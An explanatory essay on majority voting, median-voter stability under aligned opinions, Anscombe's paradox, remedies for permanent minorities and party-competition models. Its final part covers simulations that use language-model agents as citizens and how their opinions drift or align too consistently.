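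These "chaos theorems" made many researchers pessimistic about majority rule. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller reply that plausible series of votes will probably end in the central area. A rough calculation supports them for large populations. With 2,500 voters whose opinions on two issues are random, as at the start of the simulations, a single vote can move policy at most about 0.04 further from the centre. Moving it from the centre to the edge of the square would take at least 25 votes, and someone would have to choose every proposal for that purpose.

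### Why a single axis ends the cycles

Now suppose that all the voters' opinion vectors lie on one straight line, however many issues there are. Take any proposal off the line and draw the perpendicular from it to the line. By Pythagoras' theorem, every voter's distances satisfy

(distance to the proposal)² = (distance to the foot)² + (length of the perpendicular)²

where the foot is the point at which the perpendicular meets the line. The foot is nearer than the proposal to every voter, so only points on the line need further comparison.

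With an odd number of voters, one of them holds the median position, with as many voters on one side as on the other. If the median is put to a vote against any other point on the line, the median voter and everyone on the side away from that point are nearer to the median, and together they are more than half of the voters. The median position therefore defeats every other proposal, on or off the line, and cannot be part of a majority-voting cycle.

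For example, five voters each hold the same opinion on cannabis as on the wealth tax, with values of −0.8, −0.3, +0.1, +0.4 and +0.9. The median position is (+0.1, +0.1). For a proposal at (+0.7, −0.1), the closest point on the line through the voters' positions is (+0.3, +0.3). The three voters at +0.1 and below, a majority, are all nearer to the median than to the proposal.

The proof requires everyone to weigh the issues in the same way. If Anna cares only about cannabis and Ben only about the tax, one proposal can be nearer for her and further for him even though their opinions lie on the same line. The proof also requires perfect alignment. At the global alignment of 0.6 in the main repulsion run, voters are scattered around the line and cycles are possible again.

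The median voter does not have to be moderate. If 51 per cent of voters are at +1 on every issue and 49 per cent are at −1, the median voter belongs to the larger camp and the winning policy is +1 on every issue. Alignment makes the outcome stable, but the outcome is a compromise only if some voters hold positions in the middle.

### Anscombe's paradox

Many decisions are simply yes or no, and a separate vote on each issue might seem certain to satisfy most people. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in 1976 that it can frustrate them. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, illustrate this with five voters and three issues:

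| Voter | Cannabis | Nuclear power | Wealth tax | Issues won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |

Every issue passes by three votes to two, but voters 1, 2 and 3 each lose on two of the three issues. In a vote on the whole package, the five would therefore reject it by three to two, and the same majority would prefer the package that does the opposite on every issue.

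Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023), in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*, give another reading, in which each column is one of three seats in a government and each answer shows which of two parties the voter prefers for that seat. One party wins all three seats if people vote seat by seat, but the other party wins if they choose a single party to fill the whole government.

The paradox also gives the losers a reason to trade votes. Voters 1, 2 and 3 could agree to reject everything, each giving up the one policy they like in return for help against the two they dislike. But voters 4 and 5 can break this pact by offering voter 1 legal cannabis alone, which is exactly what voter 1 wants and which voters 4 and 5 prefer to nothing. A majority then prefers to add nuclear power (voters 2, 4 and 5), and another majority prefers to add the wealth tax as well (voters 3, 4 and 5).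 All three policies have now passed, and voters 1, 2 and 3 again have a reason to reject everything, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

### When the paradox cannot occur

Wagner (1983), in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths*, gave a simple condition that prevents it. If the winning side averages at least three quarters of the vote across the issues, a majority cannot lose on most of them. To see why, suppose that a share f of the voters, more than half, each win on fewer than half the issues. Even if everybody else wins on all of them, the average share of issues won is less than

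f/2 + (1 − f) = 1 − f/2

which is below 3/4 because f exceeds 1/2. The average share of issues that voters win is the same number as the average size of the winning side, so that must be below 3/4 too. In the five-voter example it is 0.6.

Constantinescu and Wattenhofer also report that the paradox cannot occur if every pair of voters disagrees on less than about 41 per cent of the issues, so it requires a divided population.

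Another condition, from Laffond and Lainé, is closer to the idea of an ideological dimension. Preferences are "single-switch" if the issues can be ordered, with the wording of some reversed, so that each voter's yes answers form an unbroken run from one end of the list. Voters on a left–right axis have single-switch preferences if each issue splits them at a point on the axis. Given three left-wing policies, for example, someone far to the left might support all three, a moderate left-winger only the two most popular, and a centrist only one.

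Under this condition, the median voter's side wins on each issue, and no other package can beat the one made up of these winning positions. The correlations between issues can still be modest, so a population can avoid the paradox without forming two camps. For example, if 75 per cent of people support one policy, 25 per cent support another, and all supporters of the less popular policy also support the more popular one, the correlation is only 0.33.

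Baharav and colleagues proved that the condition still works if some issues are more important than others, provided everyone agrees on their importance. It can fail if voters weigh the issues differently. In general, determining whether any package beats the issue-by-issue result is NP-hard, so no fast method works in every case unless P equals NP. They suggest this is partly reassuring, since opponents would also struggle to find a package that beats the issue-by-issue result.

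### Fifty-one against forty-nine

In a fully aligned population of 100, suppose that 51 voters answer yes on every issue and 49 answer no. Anscombe's paradox cannot occur because the same 51 people form the majority on every issue, and the other 49 lose every vote.

If 100 voters instead have unrelated opinions on 28 issues, and each issue still passes by 51 to 49, the average voter wins on 51 per cent of the issues, as in the aligned population. But about 95 per cent of voters now win on between 9 and 19 issues and almost nobody loses on all of them, whereas in the aligned population one camp wins on every issue and the other loses on every issue.

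Even partial alignment leaves many more people on the losing side of most issues. If yes-or-no answers on the 28 issues have a correlation of 0.2, between 12 and 15 per cent of people win on six issues or fewer, depending on how the correlation arises. If opinions are unrelated, about 0.1 per cent do.

Alignment prevents whoever sets the order of votes from controlling the outcome, but it also allows a small shift in opinion to change every policy. If two members of the larger camp change sides, the vote becomes 49 to 51 on every issue, reversing all 28 decisions. When opinions are unrelated, two random voters who reversed all their opinions would overturn only about seven decisions, because on most issues at least one of them was already on the losing side.

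Anthony Downs, who developed the spatial theory of elections in the 1950s, expected such reversals to destabilise democracy. He argued that in a divided electorate, either one side keeps winning until the other revolts, or the two sides alternate in power and policy swings between extremes.

In the five-voter example, voters with mixed opinions could form a new majority by trading votes. The 49 voters in the smaller camp of the aligned population can't do this, because the other 51 already get everything they want without them. A deal becomes possible only if some of the 51 care much more about one issue than another, or fear losing the next election. The minority can then offer them support on that issue, or promise to show restraint later.

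### Remedies for a permanent minority

Some proposed voting methods address a frustrated majority rather than a permanent minority. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) measures how far a package must depart from the issue-by-issue result to win majority approval. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer proved that there is always a package that follows the majority on more than half the issues and has more supporters than opponents, except when the population is evenly split on every issue. In that case they can guarantee only a tie. They also give an efficient way to find such a package. In the five-voter example, dropping the wealth tax is enough, since voters 1, 2, 4 and 5 then each agree with two of the three decisions and only voter 3 objects. But this does not help the 49, because the package they dislike already has majority support.

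A three-quarters majority requirement, which some constitutions impose for amendments, would stop the larger camp from passing anything. It would protect the smaller camp only on issues where its members prefer the existing policy. If they wanted change, the requirement would block them even after they had become the majority.

Other methods let people put more weight on the issues they care about most. Baharav and colleagues mention two:

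- **Storable votes.** People can save votes from one decision and use them in a later one. Suppose that each voter has 28 votes for 28 issues. If the 49 cast two votes each on 14 issues and none on the rest, while the 51 spread their votes evenly, the minority wins those 14 by 98 to 51.
- **Quadratic voting.** People buy votes with a fixed number of credits, and the price of casting several votes on one issue is the square of their number. With 28 credits, a voter can cast two votes on only seven issues, at four credits each. The same strategy now wins seven issues.

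Both results depend on the camps having different priorities. If the 51 concentrate on the same issues as the 49, they win them all again and the minority gains nothing.

Proportional methods don't rely on this. In the method of equal shares, everyone starts with the same budget, and the supporters of each decision share its cost. People on the losing side spend nothing, so if they keep losing, they can eventually afford to win a decision. Ideally, a camp with 49 per cent of the voters would decide about 49 per cent of the issues.

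The drawback of proportional decisions is that a majority opposes some of them. If a majority camp with a share p of the voters decides the same share of the issues, the average voter wins on p² + (1 − p)² of them, compared with p under majority rule. This lowers the average from 51 to 50 per cent when the camps split 51 to 49, and from 80 to 68 per cent when they split 80 to 20. The loss is therefore smallest where a permanent minority is largest. Proportional decisions also give people a reason to misreport their opinions, for example by opposing a popular proposal that will pass anyway in order to save their budget.

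### Parties that search for votes

In most elections, people choose between parties instead of deciding each issue. In the standard theory, two parties that care only about winning move towards the median voter if there is one dimension. With several dimensions and fully informed parties, the theory predicts that platforms will keep changing, because a challenger can always find one that defeats the incumbent's. But real parties keep fairly stable platforms, and challengers often lose.

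Kollman, Miller and Page (1992), in *Adaptive Parties in Spatial Elections*, explained this by giving parties less information. Their parties learn about voters only from polls and improve their platforms by trial and error. All three search methods led the parties towards each other, and a well-placed incumbent could be hard to beat.

The same researchers studied the effect of aligned voters in *Political Parties and Electoral Landscapes* (1993). The main simulations had 2,501 voters and ten issues, with nine possible positions on each. Every voter also attached a strength of 0, 1 or 2 to each issue. A voter's dissatisfaction with a platform was

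strength₁ × (gap on issue 1)² + … + strength₁₀ × (gap on issue 10)²

and the voter chose the party with the lower total. The two parties started with random platforms. In each election, the incumbent stayed where it was, while the challenger tested nearby platforms on random samples of 251 voters and adopted the best it found. The winner then became the next incumbent. With at most 100 polls per campaign, a challenger could test only a minute fraction of the 3.5 billion possible platforms.

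By the fourth election, winning platforms were among the most central 1 per cent of all platforms, but the parties remained some distance apart and kept moving around the central region. Challengers won almost every time at first but only about a quarter of the time by the tenth election, although the model gave incumbents no built-in advantage. The remaining improvements were small and hard to find.

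In some runs, each voter's positions on all ten issues lay within one step of a personal starting point. This produced correlations between issues of about 0.9, far higher than in American surveys. Even then, parties moved to moderate platforms and did not become noticeably more consistent across issues. But the starting points were spread evenly along the scale, so these voters were aligned without being split into two camps.

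Kollman and colleagues give conflicting answers on whether alignment makes the search easier. They measure how "rugged" the electoral landscape is, meaning how often a party would lose votes by moving either way on an issue, or gain votes by moving either way. A party on a rugged landscape can get stuck on a platform that no small change would improve. In their results section, they report that aligned voters make the landscape slightly less rugged, but in their discussion they state that aligned voters make it more rugged and slow the parties down. The differences between aligned and unaligned voters were mostly too small to be statistically significant, so the simulations do not settle the question.

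If voters respond gradually to platforms, parties may not get stuck. *The Dynamics of Adaptive Parties under Spatial Voting* (Miller and Stadler, 1994) models voters who are more likely, but not certain, to choose the nearer party. In the simple version of the model, both parties always ended up at the average of voters' positions, weighted by strength. This average can differ greatly from the median. With 51 voters at +1 and 49 at −1, all equally strong, the median is +1 but the average is +0.02, almost midway between the two groups.

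### Fewer dimensions and the pull of the centre

Parties may leave the centre if voters can stay at home. Venegeroles (2025), in *Beyond the Median Voter*, studied two equally strong parties that adjust their positions to win more votes. A voter is satisfied with a party with probability

s = exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

where σ measures tolerance. (This is the simplest case, with equal tolerance in every direction.) A voter who is satisfied with only one party votes for it, one who is satisfied with both chooses at random, and one who is satisfied with neither abstains. If s₁ and s₂ are the probabilities for the two parties, party 1 can expect a vote with probability

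s₁(1 − s₂) + ½s₁s₂

When both parties are at the centre, they satisfy the same voters and have to share them. Moving apart loses some of these voters but reduces the overlap. Venegeroles calculated the share of the whole electorate that each party must be able to attract at the centre before it pays to stay there:

| Dimensions | One central group of voters | Two very distant camps |
|---|---|---|
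| 1 | 38% | 46% |
| 2 | 21% | 26% |
| 3 | 8% | 10% |

Reducing two dimensions to one raises the threshold by 17 to 20 percentage points. Splitting the voters into two camps raises it by 8 points in one dimension and by less in two or three. Venegeroles concludes that losing a dimension drives parties apart more than dividing the voters does, which could explain why American parties polarised while public opinion on single issues changed little. If turnout is 60 per cent and the two parties split the vote equally, each gets the votes of 30 per cent of the electorate, which is enough to keep them at the centre in two dimensions but not in one.

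Comparing thresholds alone can mislead, because adding a dimension also reduces the number of votes available at the centre. Suppose that tolerance is 0.7 times the spread of opinion on each axis and that voters form one central group. At the centre, each party would get the votes of 35 per cent of the electorate in one dimension, which is below the threshold, and 23 per cent in two, which is above the lower threshold that applies there. The parties therefore separate in one dimension and stay together in two, as Venegeroles predicts. They have less to gain from moving apart in two dimensions because only 60 per cent of the voters satisfied with one party are also satisfied with the other, compared with 77 per cent in one dimension. But turnout at the centre falls from 70 to 46 per cent, so in this model adding a dimension leads to widespread abstention as well as moderate parties.

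The thresholds also assume that voters are most tolerant in the directions in which opinions vary most, so they are hard to apply to a population that is gradually becoming aligned. The formula for votes can be applied directly to such a population. With tolerance fixed at 0.7 times the spread on a single issue, two parties would start to leave the centre once the correlation between two issues exceeded about 0.15. For any tolerance between about 0.64 and 1.14 times the spread, the parties would stay at the centre if the issues were unrelated and separate if the issues were fully aligned.

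Venegeroles writes that the results "definitively confirm" that fewer dimensions cause polarisation, but they show this only for parties and voters who behave as the model assumes. The crucial assumption is that voters abstain when neither party is close enough to their views. With a single dimension and everyone voting for the nearer party, both parties move to the median instead. Whether alignment pushes parties apart in practice depends on how many people would abstain rather than vote for a party some distance from their views.

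### When voters follow parties

In these models, voters keep their opinions while parties move. Geyer and Mellacher (2024), in *Simulating Party Competition in Dynamic Voter Distributions*, let both adapt. Their 1,000 voters have positions on two dimensions and vote for the nearest party. Each voter's position x on either dimension then changes to

(1 − α − β)x + α · (average of voters within the confidence bound) + β · (position of the voter's party)

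For example, a voter at 0.20 whose neighbours average 0 and whose party is at 0.40 moves to 0.182 if α is 0.1 and β is 0.01. Parties follow one of four strategies devised by the political scientist Michael Laver:

- **Stickers** never move.
- **Aggregators** move to the average position of their current supporters.
- **Predators** move towards the largest party.
- **Hunters** keep going in the same direction while they gain votes and otherwise try another direction at random.

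The simulations covered 620 combinations of two to 16 parties, with 100 runs for each setting. When voters' opinions were fixed, hunters did best, closely followed by aggregators, and predators did worst. Once voters influenced one another, many gathered in a few clusters separated by empty space. Hunters then learned little from small moves, and aggregators usually won because they followed their supporters.

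Predators could win if parties had much more influence on voters than other voters did. They could then take their original supporters with them as they moved towards a stronger rival. But this success disappeared when Geyer and Mellacher added small random changes to voters' opinions. Aggregators then did best in almost all settings, but hunters did best in those with social influence alone and a very narrow confidence bound. The simulations therefore give little support to the idea that mainstream parties should copy a successful extremist party.

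Party influence generally made voters and parties more polarised, even in settings where conversation alone would have produced consensus. It also reduced "voter misery", the distance between voters and the parties they supported. This measure can fall because parties persuade voters to change their minds, so a fall doesn't necessarily mean that parties represent people better.

The paper doesn't measure alignment, but the rule implies that if there are two parties and voters listen only to their own, everyone ends up at one of two points. Two points always lie on a line, so global alignment becomes 1 even if the dimensions are unrelated. With three parties, voters can end up at the corners of a triangle, so their opinions still vary along two dimensions. A two-party system could therefore create the single axis along which its parties compete. Following party cues on each issue can have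 the same effect.

### Losing an issue

The number of dimensions may also affect how many parties survive. *Political spaces, dimensionality decline and party competition* (2013) describes simulations in which a two-dimensional issue space shrinks to one dimension, or one of the two issues becomes much less important. In both cases, the number of parties fell and votes became less fragmented. The further a party was from the average voter, the more likely it was to disappear.

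Parties that never moved made up a larger share of the survivors. There were fewer large parties that adapted to gain votes, although size protected the few that remained. An earlier version, *Changing dimensionality in the political issue space* (2012), found some of these large parties close to the centre, where competition was most intense.

Suppose the four-corner population has one party in each corner. If the wealth tax stops mattering, parties disappear because the two that support legal cannabis become interchangeable to voters, as do the two that oppose it. If the issues instead become aligned, both still matter, but voters leave two of the corners and the parties there lose their supporters. A simulation in which an issue disappears is therefore only an approximate guide to the effects of alignment.

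When candidates compete on a single dimension, whether their positions converge can depend on how many of them there are. *Replicating Electoral Success* models candidates who copy the positions of previous winners. If voters are evenly spread and each election has two, three or four candidates, the candidates' positions converge to the centre. With five or more they do not, and simulations tended to produce two clusters.

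### Proximity and directional voting

All the party models that state a voting rule use proximity voting, which experiments suggest is more common than directional voting. But some of the conclusions would change if people voted by Rabinowitz and Macdonald's directional score instead.

| Situation | Proximity voting | Directional voting |
|---|---|---|
| All voters on one line | The median voter's position wins | The median voter's favourite wins, but it is as extreme as voters will accept |
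| Several unaligned issues | Majority cycles are possible | Majority cycles are possible |
| Packages of yes-or-no decisions | Anscombe's paradox is possible | The same packages win |

On a line, the median voter decides the outcome under both rules, but under the directional rule she wants the strongest available proposal on her side, not one that matches her own opinion. In the first example, Ben would prefer P to Q under this rule, because P favours legal cannabis and Q is neutral. P would then defeat both other proposals, and the cycle would disappear. Voters whose opinions point in three very different directions can still produce a cycle.

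The rules agree on yes-or-no packages because every package is equally extreme. When voters compare candidates, the two scores differ only in the penalty for extremity, which is the same for every package. The results for the 51 and the 49 do not depend on how voters judge distance, because people vote on each issue separately.

Proximity and directional voting differ most when parties compete for voters with mild opinions. Suppose that 51 per cent of voters are at +0.1 on every issue, 49 per cent are at −0.1, and everyone votes. Under proximity voting, two parties that care only about winning would both move to +0.1. Under directional voting, both would move as far towards the positive end as voters would accept, so a population that barely disagreed would get an extreme government.

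## Language-model agents as simulated citizens

In the models described so far, a formula determines how an agent's opinion changes. Some researchers now use a large language model instead, which is a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. A written prompt describes a person and includes messages from other agents. The language model answers as that person, and the simulation records the answer as the agent's new opinion.

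Language models let agents argue in words, which Starnini and colleagues note that numerical models of opinion dynamics have largely left out. In an argument-exchange model, the researcher must list every argument and decide which issues it supports, whereas a language model can write new arguments. The researcher also doesn't have to choose a confidence bound or a strength of repulsion, but whatever replaces these parameters is hidden inside the language model.

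### One simulation step by step

Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, simulated 1,000 agents using GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Each agent's opinion was left, moderate left, neutral, moderate right or right, and 40 per cent began as neutral. The agents had no age, party or life story, and their first contacts were mostly near neighbours in a network. Every round had three stages:

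1. **Self-expression.** The language model writes reasons for the agent's current opinion.
2. **Communication.** The agent chooses an existing contact or a random stranger, and the language model writes a message to persuade them. This creates a link between the two, which breaks if the agent later declines to continue.
3. **Opinion update.** The language model reads the messages from the agent's contacts and states the agent's new opinion on the five-point scale.

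In separate simulations, the share of neutral agents fell from 40 per cent to 0.4 per cent when they discussed gun control, to 5.1 per cent for an abortion ban and to 22.5 per cent for which party to support. Agents moved to both sides and increasingly talked to agents on their own side, though they were not prompted to.

The left-wing camp was larger, partly because of the language model's bias. When two agents with the same right-wing opinion talked, one sometimes switched to the left, but left-wing agents never switched to the right. In one case, the model had a neutral agent declare support for the Democrats. Piao and colleagues then made the model check its output against the agent's opinion and rewrite anything inconsistent. Two camps still formed, now of similar size, and the researchers concluded that interaction had caused the polarisation.

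The self-check is not enough to establish this. It corrects the bias to the left, but a language model that keeps writing reasons for an opinion might move away from neutral even if no other agent replied. The polarisation score is also the average distance from neutral, so a population whose members all moved to the far left would get the highest score.

### Drift towards agreement

Other simulations have mostly found the opposite. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025), agents discussed whether a boat was still the same boat. They accepted opposing views more often than they rejected them, which promoted consensus even when every agent started at one extreme or the other.

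*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) tested five language models for repulsion by giving an agent with strong opinions a hostile neighbour. The agent's opinions either moved towards the neighbour's or did not change. When two communities started with different opinions, the gap between them shrank to between 38 and 55 per cent of its original size. The gap persisted only when the prompt told agents to favour information that confirmed their views, which amounts to the researcher setting a rule of influence in words instead of numbers.

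Experiments have found little repulsion in people, so its absence does not by itself make the agents unrealistic. Comparing the agents directly with people is more informative. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, using an experiment in which people rated a political statement, saw other participants' ratings and could then change their own. They gave 12 language models the age, personality and other traits of 341 participants and showed them the same ratings.

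Among the human participants, the correlation between how far their rating was from other people's average and how much they changed it was about 0.32. It was higher for 11 of the 12 language models, and around 0.5 for several. The human participants also changed their ratings less overall than the models did. When choosing whom to follow, the models picked people whose views were further from their own than the human participants did. Agents like these have too little homophily and too much conformity, and both make lasting camps less likely.

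### What happens when the agents don't talk

Agents may also change their opinions without any influence from others. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) tested this with groups of ten agents who discussed subsidies for electric vehicles for 20 rounds. Each agent read all the others' statements and answered six survey questions after each round. In a control run, the agents answered the same questions without writing or reading any statements. The spread of opinions began at 0.47 on a scale from −1 to +1, and the table shows the final spread.

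| Language model | With discussion | Without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

All four groups moved closer together during discussion, but the control shows that discussion was not always the cause. The agents using Claude Opus 5 converged just as much without discussion. Those using Claude Sonnet 5 converged more without it, so discussion reduced their convergence. With GPT-4.1, the agents drifted apart without discussion, so discussion had twice the effect that the fall from 0.47 to 0.34 suggests.

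Discussion mattered more when the prompts described people firmly committed to one side. All of these agents stayed on their side without discussion, but 40 per cent of those using Claude Opus 5 changed sides after it. No group polarised from a neutral start. The agents of Piao and colleagues did polarise, but they began with a range of opinions and chose their own contacts.

This control removes both hearing others and writing arguments. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. They had six simulated South Koreans, three on each side of a policy question, debate for three rounds. In one control, the "sealed monologue", agents wrote arguments but saw only their own. In another, they just answered the question again.

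In the debates, between 35 and 50 per cent of agents changed sides, and most rooms ended with a clear majority. For five of the six language models tested, the sealed monologues ended with nearly the same average split. When agents answered again without writing anything, the rooms ended close to evenly divided. Most of the movement therefore seems to come from agents writing their own arguments rather than hearing those of others. Other agents had some effect, mainly on the one question that clearly divided the simulated population.

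Far fewer agents changed sides when one line in the prompt reminded them of their starting position. The researcher's wording therefore affects how stubborn the agents are, much as a parameter does in a numerical model.

Jang and colleagues also compared their agents with participants in a deliberative poll held in 2017 on the future of two South Korean nuclear reactors. They built the agents from 498 people's survey answers, but the agents did not reproduce the participants' initial opinions or how those opinions changed.

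### Several issues and votes

Few of these simulations follow the same agents across several issues. The three largest sets of results above come from agents that dealt with one issue at a time, so they cannot show whether conversation creates an ideological dimension. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) tracks opinions on several topics among agents based on Italian political coalitions, but compares opinion changes separately for each topic. On nuclear energy, two coalitions jumped towards neutrality, whereas a numerical rule that averages opinions predicted a gradual shift.

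Simulations that end in a vote are also rare. In Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues' *PoliticalSim* (2026), 100 agents each vote for one of seven parties, see the totals and vote again, without discussing their choice. The parties differ along a single policy scale, so the ideological dimension is built in from the start. The version based on real countries gives each party positions on two issues, but derives both from whether the party is progressive, centrist or conservative.

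*LLM Economist* (2025) has agents elect one of themselves to set taxes. In a run with three agents, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off. The third worker was in a permanent minority, like the 49 in the aligned population, but because of economic interests instead of opinions on many issues.

### More consistent than real people

Language models give simulated people opinions that fit together too well, which would be another problem for a simulation of several issues. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three language models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real Americans and asked them survey questions. The table compares the models' answers with those of real respondents to one of the surveys, which covered subjects such as climate,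 taxes and care for veterans. A value of 1 would mean that the simulated and real populations were the same.

| Simulated value divided by human value | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between opinions on different subjects | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Spread of opinions within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |

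GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced of the three, was the least realistic. It answered all the questions at once, while the other two answered them separately, which may have made its answers more consistent.

The average correlation between issues in the 2016 American survey was 0.20. Multiplying it by 1.6 to 4.6, the range Bang and colleagues found across three surveys, gives 0.32 to 0.92. In a simulation with 28 issues, global alignment, A, would then be between 0.34 and 0.92 instead of 0.23. The repulsion model took about 400,000 meetings to bring A to 0.6, but a population of language-model agents could start above that level.

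Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared answers from 28 language models with Americans' 2024 answers to 52 questions. They measured alignment with a quantity almost identical to A. Alignment was substantially higher for the models, which also missed some of the weaker dimensions in people's opinions.

The problem is not limited to the United States. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, created 14,000 simulated respondents, each based on a real person in one of 28 countries in the European Social Survey. They measured the effective number of dimensions with the participation ratio. Its usual formula is

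(λ₁ + … + λ_M)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_M²)

where the λs are the variances along the principal components. The ratio is 1 if all variation lies along one axis and M if it is spread evenly over M dimensions. For 15 questions, it was 9.7 for the real people but only 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. If the variances come from a correlation matrix, these values correspond to a typical correlation of 0.20 among people and nearly 0.4 among simulated respondents.

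Suchecki and Florès attribute the difference to how language models use the description of a person. The models give roughly the answer typical of someone with those traits, whereas real people with the same traits often disagree. Asking a model repeatedly does not restore this variety, since its answers varied far less between runs than answers did between similar people.

Researchers can make the answers more random, for example by raising the "temperature", a setting that makes unlikely words more common. This weakens the correlations, but it also makes agents contradict themselves. Bang and colleagues found that, with one language model, such methods made answers change about twice as much between two interviews as real people's did. In a simulation of social influence, this noise could be mistaken for persuasion.

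Their alternative is to give each simulated person lasting quirks, such as being more liberal on taxes than most of their party. Following Converse's account of public opinion, they give more quirks to people with little interest in politics. Correlations between answers on different subjects then came close to the human level in the first survey, and the answers stayed stable. But the researchers chose how common the quirks should be, so part of the population's alignment again depends on a number they set by hand.

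### Separating conversation from training

Unlike a numerical model, a language model has no separate rule for repulsion that a researcher could remove. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues tried to infer the hidden rule by fitting standard formulas to their agents' opinions, but for some language models the best-fitting formula differed between two topics, electric vehicles and a four-day working week.

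Alignment across issues is especially hard to interpret because the training text contains many arguments by people with the usual combinations of opinions. A language model playing an opponent of gun control may therefore express conservative opinions on other issues too. Giving agents unrelated starting opinions doesn't prevent this, since the model can gradually replace opinions that don't fit the usual combinations, even if the agent never interacts with others.

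The controls used by Jang and colleagues could separate this effect from social influence if researchers extended them to several issues. Suppose that agents start with unrelated opinions on ten issues, and that researchers run the simulation in three versions with the same people, prompts and number of rounds. These are invented results:

| Version | Average correlation | A |
|---|---|---|
| Start of every run | 0 | 0.10 |
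| Agents only answer the questions again | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| Agents write arguments but read only their own | 0.4 | 0.46 |
| Agents write arguments and read each other's | 0.5 | 0.55 |

Of the 0.45 rise in A when the agents converse, 0.36 occurs without any contact between them, and only the remaining 0.09 depends on reading what others write. If A instead stayed near 0.10 in the two control versions, the agents would need contact to become aligned.

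Even then, the training text could determine which opinions go together, because the same language model writes every agent's messages. Researchers could check this by repeating the experiment with invented local disputes that have no established left-wing or right-wing side. If contact between agents still aligned their opinions, but in different combinations from run to run, familiar combinations of political views learned from the training text would be an unlikely explanation.

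The controls cannot show whether people would respond to the messages in the same way. To test that, researchers would need an experiment like Proma and colleagues', but with several issues, in which people and language models read the same messages and then answer the same questions.
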